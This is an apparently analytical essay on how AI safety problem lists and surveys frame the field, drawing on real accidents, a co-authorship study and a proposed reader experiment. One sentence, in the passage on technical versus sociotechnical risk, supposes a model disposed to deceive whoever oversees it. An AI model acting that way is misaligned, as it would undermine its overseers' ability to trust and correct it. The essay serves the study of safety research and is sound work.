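A list of problems can make a field look more tractable than it is. Giving each problem its own heading, background and suggested experiments can lead readers to think that researchers could solve them one by one and then be finished. Readers may also think that engineering is all that's needed if the list contains only problems an engineer could work on.

Raji and Dobbe make the second complaint about the 2016 list in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. Their three real cases each seem to fit a problem on the list:

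- **Safe exploration.** In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while the company was collecting driving data on public roads. The operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers were able to check how operators behaved but rarely did, and Raji and Dobbe report that federal investigators blamed the company's inadequate safety culture.
- **Negative side effects.** Netflix ran a competition to improve its recommendations, and a lawsuit accused it of exposing customers' private records in the process. The company stood to gain from better recommendations, while the customers bore the risk.
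- **Scalable oversight.** A Houston cancer centre put $62 million into a version of IBM's Watson that was meant to advise doctors. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer on the strength of very few patients, four of whom had lung cancer, Watson didn't change its recommendations. The project closed without any doctors trusting it enough to use it on patients.

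A better method of safe exploration might have made Uber's car less dangerous, but it wouldn't have made managers check on the operators. In the Watson case, Raji and Dobbe suggest that some tasks suit machine learning much better than others. Perhaps the hospital should have chosen a different task. That option is easy to miss if the listed problem is how to supervise a system when good feedback is expensive.

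The Uber case also makes the problems look less separable than the headings suggest. Three of the five headings are relevant to this one crash, because the company was exploring in a dangerous place, it wasn't supervising its operators, and the people at risk were bystanders who had no say in the test. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls a related kind of mistake "abstraction traps", and recommends that technical researchers look for them when they first formulate a problem, for instance by questioning what a system is supposed to optimise.

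#### How good is the critique?

Amodei and colleagues could reply that they were listing research problems about accidents in machine learning, not everything that can go wrong at a car company. An engineer can list the open problems in brake design without implying that road safety depends only on brakes. This reply is fair, but it relies on readers to remember what the list leaves out. Some agendas state their omissions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda on risks to humanity's survival, acknowledges that it neglects many other safety and social issues.

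Raji and Dobbe also chose their cases because they fitted the definitions, so the cases can't show how often accidents have organisational causes. They describe the paper as an initial investigation, but it does show that a failure can match the description of a technical problem even when most of the explanation is not technical.

Another possible reply is that safety research was always broader than its most famous list. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) systematically reviews mostly peer-reviewed work and finds a great deal of concrete research on current systems, in areas such as interpretability and resistance to attacks. The paper presents this work as an extension of existing safety practice. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI safety is only about speculative catastrophes, but a weaker one to Raji and Dobbe, because research on a present-day problem can still ignore managers,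 customers and bystanders.

In a later agenda, Anwar and colleagues write that all language model systems are sociotechnical, meaning that people and institutions are part of how they work, and they call an overly narrow technical focus a critical challenge in its own right. Ziosi and colleagues go further and record why each of their problems is still open.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around it, and that researchers should therefore integrate non-technical factors into their analysis instead of adding them on. Dobbe would probably still object to listing thirteen technical challenges and then five sociotechnical ones as a separate group.

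A purely technical list of open problems is useful for part of the field's work but misleading as a picture of the whole, because only some of the dangers come from the models themselves. If a model is disposed to deceive whoever is in charge of it, a technical remedy would help almost any organisation that used the model, so it makes sense to study the model by itself. But studying the model will accomplish very little if people get hurt because nobody uses a safeguard that works.

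The Report that Dobbe criticises is closer to a survey than an agenda, so surveys can have the weakness of technical framing too. Dobbe complains that the Report lists risks without discussing how complete the list is or how the contributors chose the risks. The Report does recommend approaches that cover organisations as well as engineering, but not in its executive summary, where busy policymakers would see them.

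The same Report is also a counterexample to the common-sense view, because it doesn't make the science look settled. It reviews the existing methods and concludes that even the best often have highly significant limitations, and that AI lacks the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. A survey can make a field look young if it compares that field with an older one.

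### Whose questions are on the list?

On Kuhn's account, a list is a sign of maturity only if researchers agree on it, so it matters which researchers are counted. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller present evidence of two communities that ask different questions. They say safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

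One study used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. The study reported that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one community. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connected a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the labels had nothing to do with who works together.

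More than half of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords, although it didn't take much to count as mixed. The calculation behind the 83.1% apparently either left out these authors or assigned each of them to a side, and both choices would make the communities look more distinct than they are. The study also gives rates for safety researchers alone (73.5%) and ethics researchers alone (68.2%), and all three percentages fit together exactly if every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics.

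The claim that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities is weaker still. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides, but the results table covers authors instead. It shows that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of this concentration therefore has nothing to do with the divide, since a few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in the network.

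The comparison of five-step paths is better evidence, and it suggests a real but moderate separation. Roytburg and Miller took their safety keywords from recent texts that consider the five problems listed in 2016, so that list was still helping to determine what counted as safety research nine years later. A paper on why managers at a car company ignored their own safety procedures could easily have been classed as ethics or left out of the study.

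They also describe the argument that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too unspecific for an engineer to act on, which helps to explain how such lists come about. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments, and it is much easier to design an experiment about whether a robot knocks over a vase than about who decides what the robot is for. A list of well-posed problems therefore tends to leave out the questions people disagree about most, which can make a field look more united than it is.

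The agreement could come from the choice of problems or contributors rather than from progress, which complicates Kuhn's test. The survey by Ji and colleagues gives a more realistic picture of how far the field agrees than the 2016 agenda does. It discusses whose values an AI system should follow, so readers learn that the field disagrees about its goals as well as its methods.

### How to test it

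There may be no direct test of how people judge the field after reading a survey or an agenda. The closest studies measured other reactions. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Vael Gates and a colleague had 28 machine learning researchers rate several short introductions to AI risk by how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical material written for machine learning researchers to more philosophical material.

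None of those ratings measures maturity, and a high rating doesn't mean a text changed anyone's mind. Commenters pointed out that the most popular item, a series of blog posts, barely mentions alignment, so readers may have liked it because there was little to disagree with. Gates and the colleague concluded that the field could use more collections of problems researchers can start on immediately. One commenter asked how the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues would have scored, but it wasn't among the materials.

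An experiment on maturity would need texts that differ in form but not in content. Researchers could write three versions of an article about RLHF, all of the same length, with the same facts and citations:

1. A survey, organised by method.
2. An agenda with precise problems, each with a starting point and a sign of success.
3. An agenda with vague problems on the same subjects.

A fourth group would read something unrelated to alignment. Each participant would get one text at random, then rate from 1 to 7 how much alignment researchers agree on their questions, methods, standards of evidence and results. Separate ratings are important because one view could be right about some of these areas and the other view about others.

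| Comparison | Common-sense view | Kuhn's account |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and precise agenda, rated for agreement on results | Survey higher | No clear prediction |
| Survey and precise agenda, rated for agreement on questions | Survey higher | Agenda at least as high |
| Precise and vague agendas, rated for agreement on questions | Little difference | Precise agenda higher |

Twenty-eight people wouldn't be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 175 people in each of the four groups, or 700 in all. If they expected a difference of half a standard deviation, they would need about 63 per group. They should recruit policymakers as well as machine learning students, since the forum reader worried about people who don't read the technical papers.

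A smaller experiment could test the headings alone. All participants would read the same text, but half would see headings like "Safety Evaluations" and half would see headings like "LLM Evaluations Are Confounded and Biased". Researchers could test "safety/performance trade-offs" the same way, by asking participants whether developers could make today's most advanced systems safe if they accepted worse performance.

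To find out whether a text makes the field look more settled than it is, the researchers would also need a standard to compare the ratings with, which they could get by asking specialists the same four questions. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 AI safety experts to learn which views were consensus and which were contested, partly because many of the field's ideas aren't written down. A larger group that included ethics researchers would make a better standard, and wide disagreement among the specialists would also be informative.

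Finally, the researchers should ask again a few months later, because an impression from a single article may fade quickly. Impressions from conversations don't always fade. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% of the people Gates had interviewed about AI risk said five or six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. In their own follow-up, the researchers could ask participants to divide an imaginary grant between applying existing alignment methods and looking for new ones. If the survey's readers put more money into existing methods than the agenda's readers did, the form of the document would have affected a decision as well as an impression.
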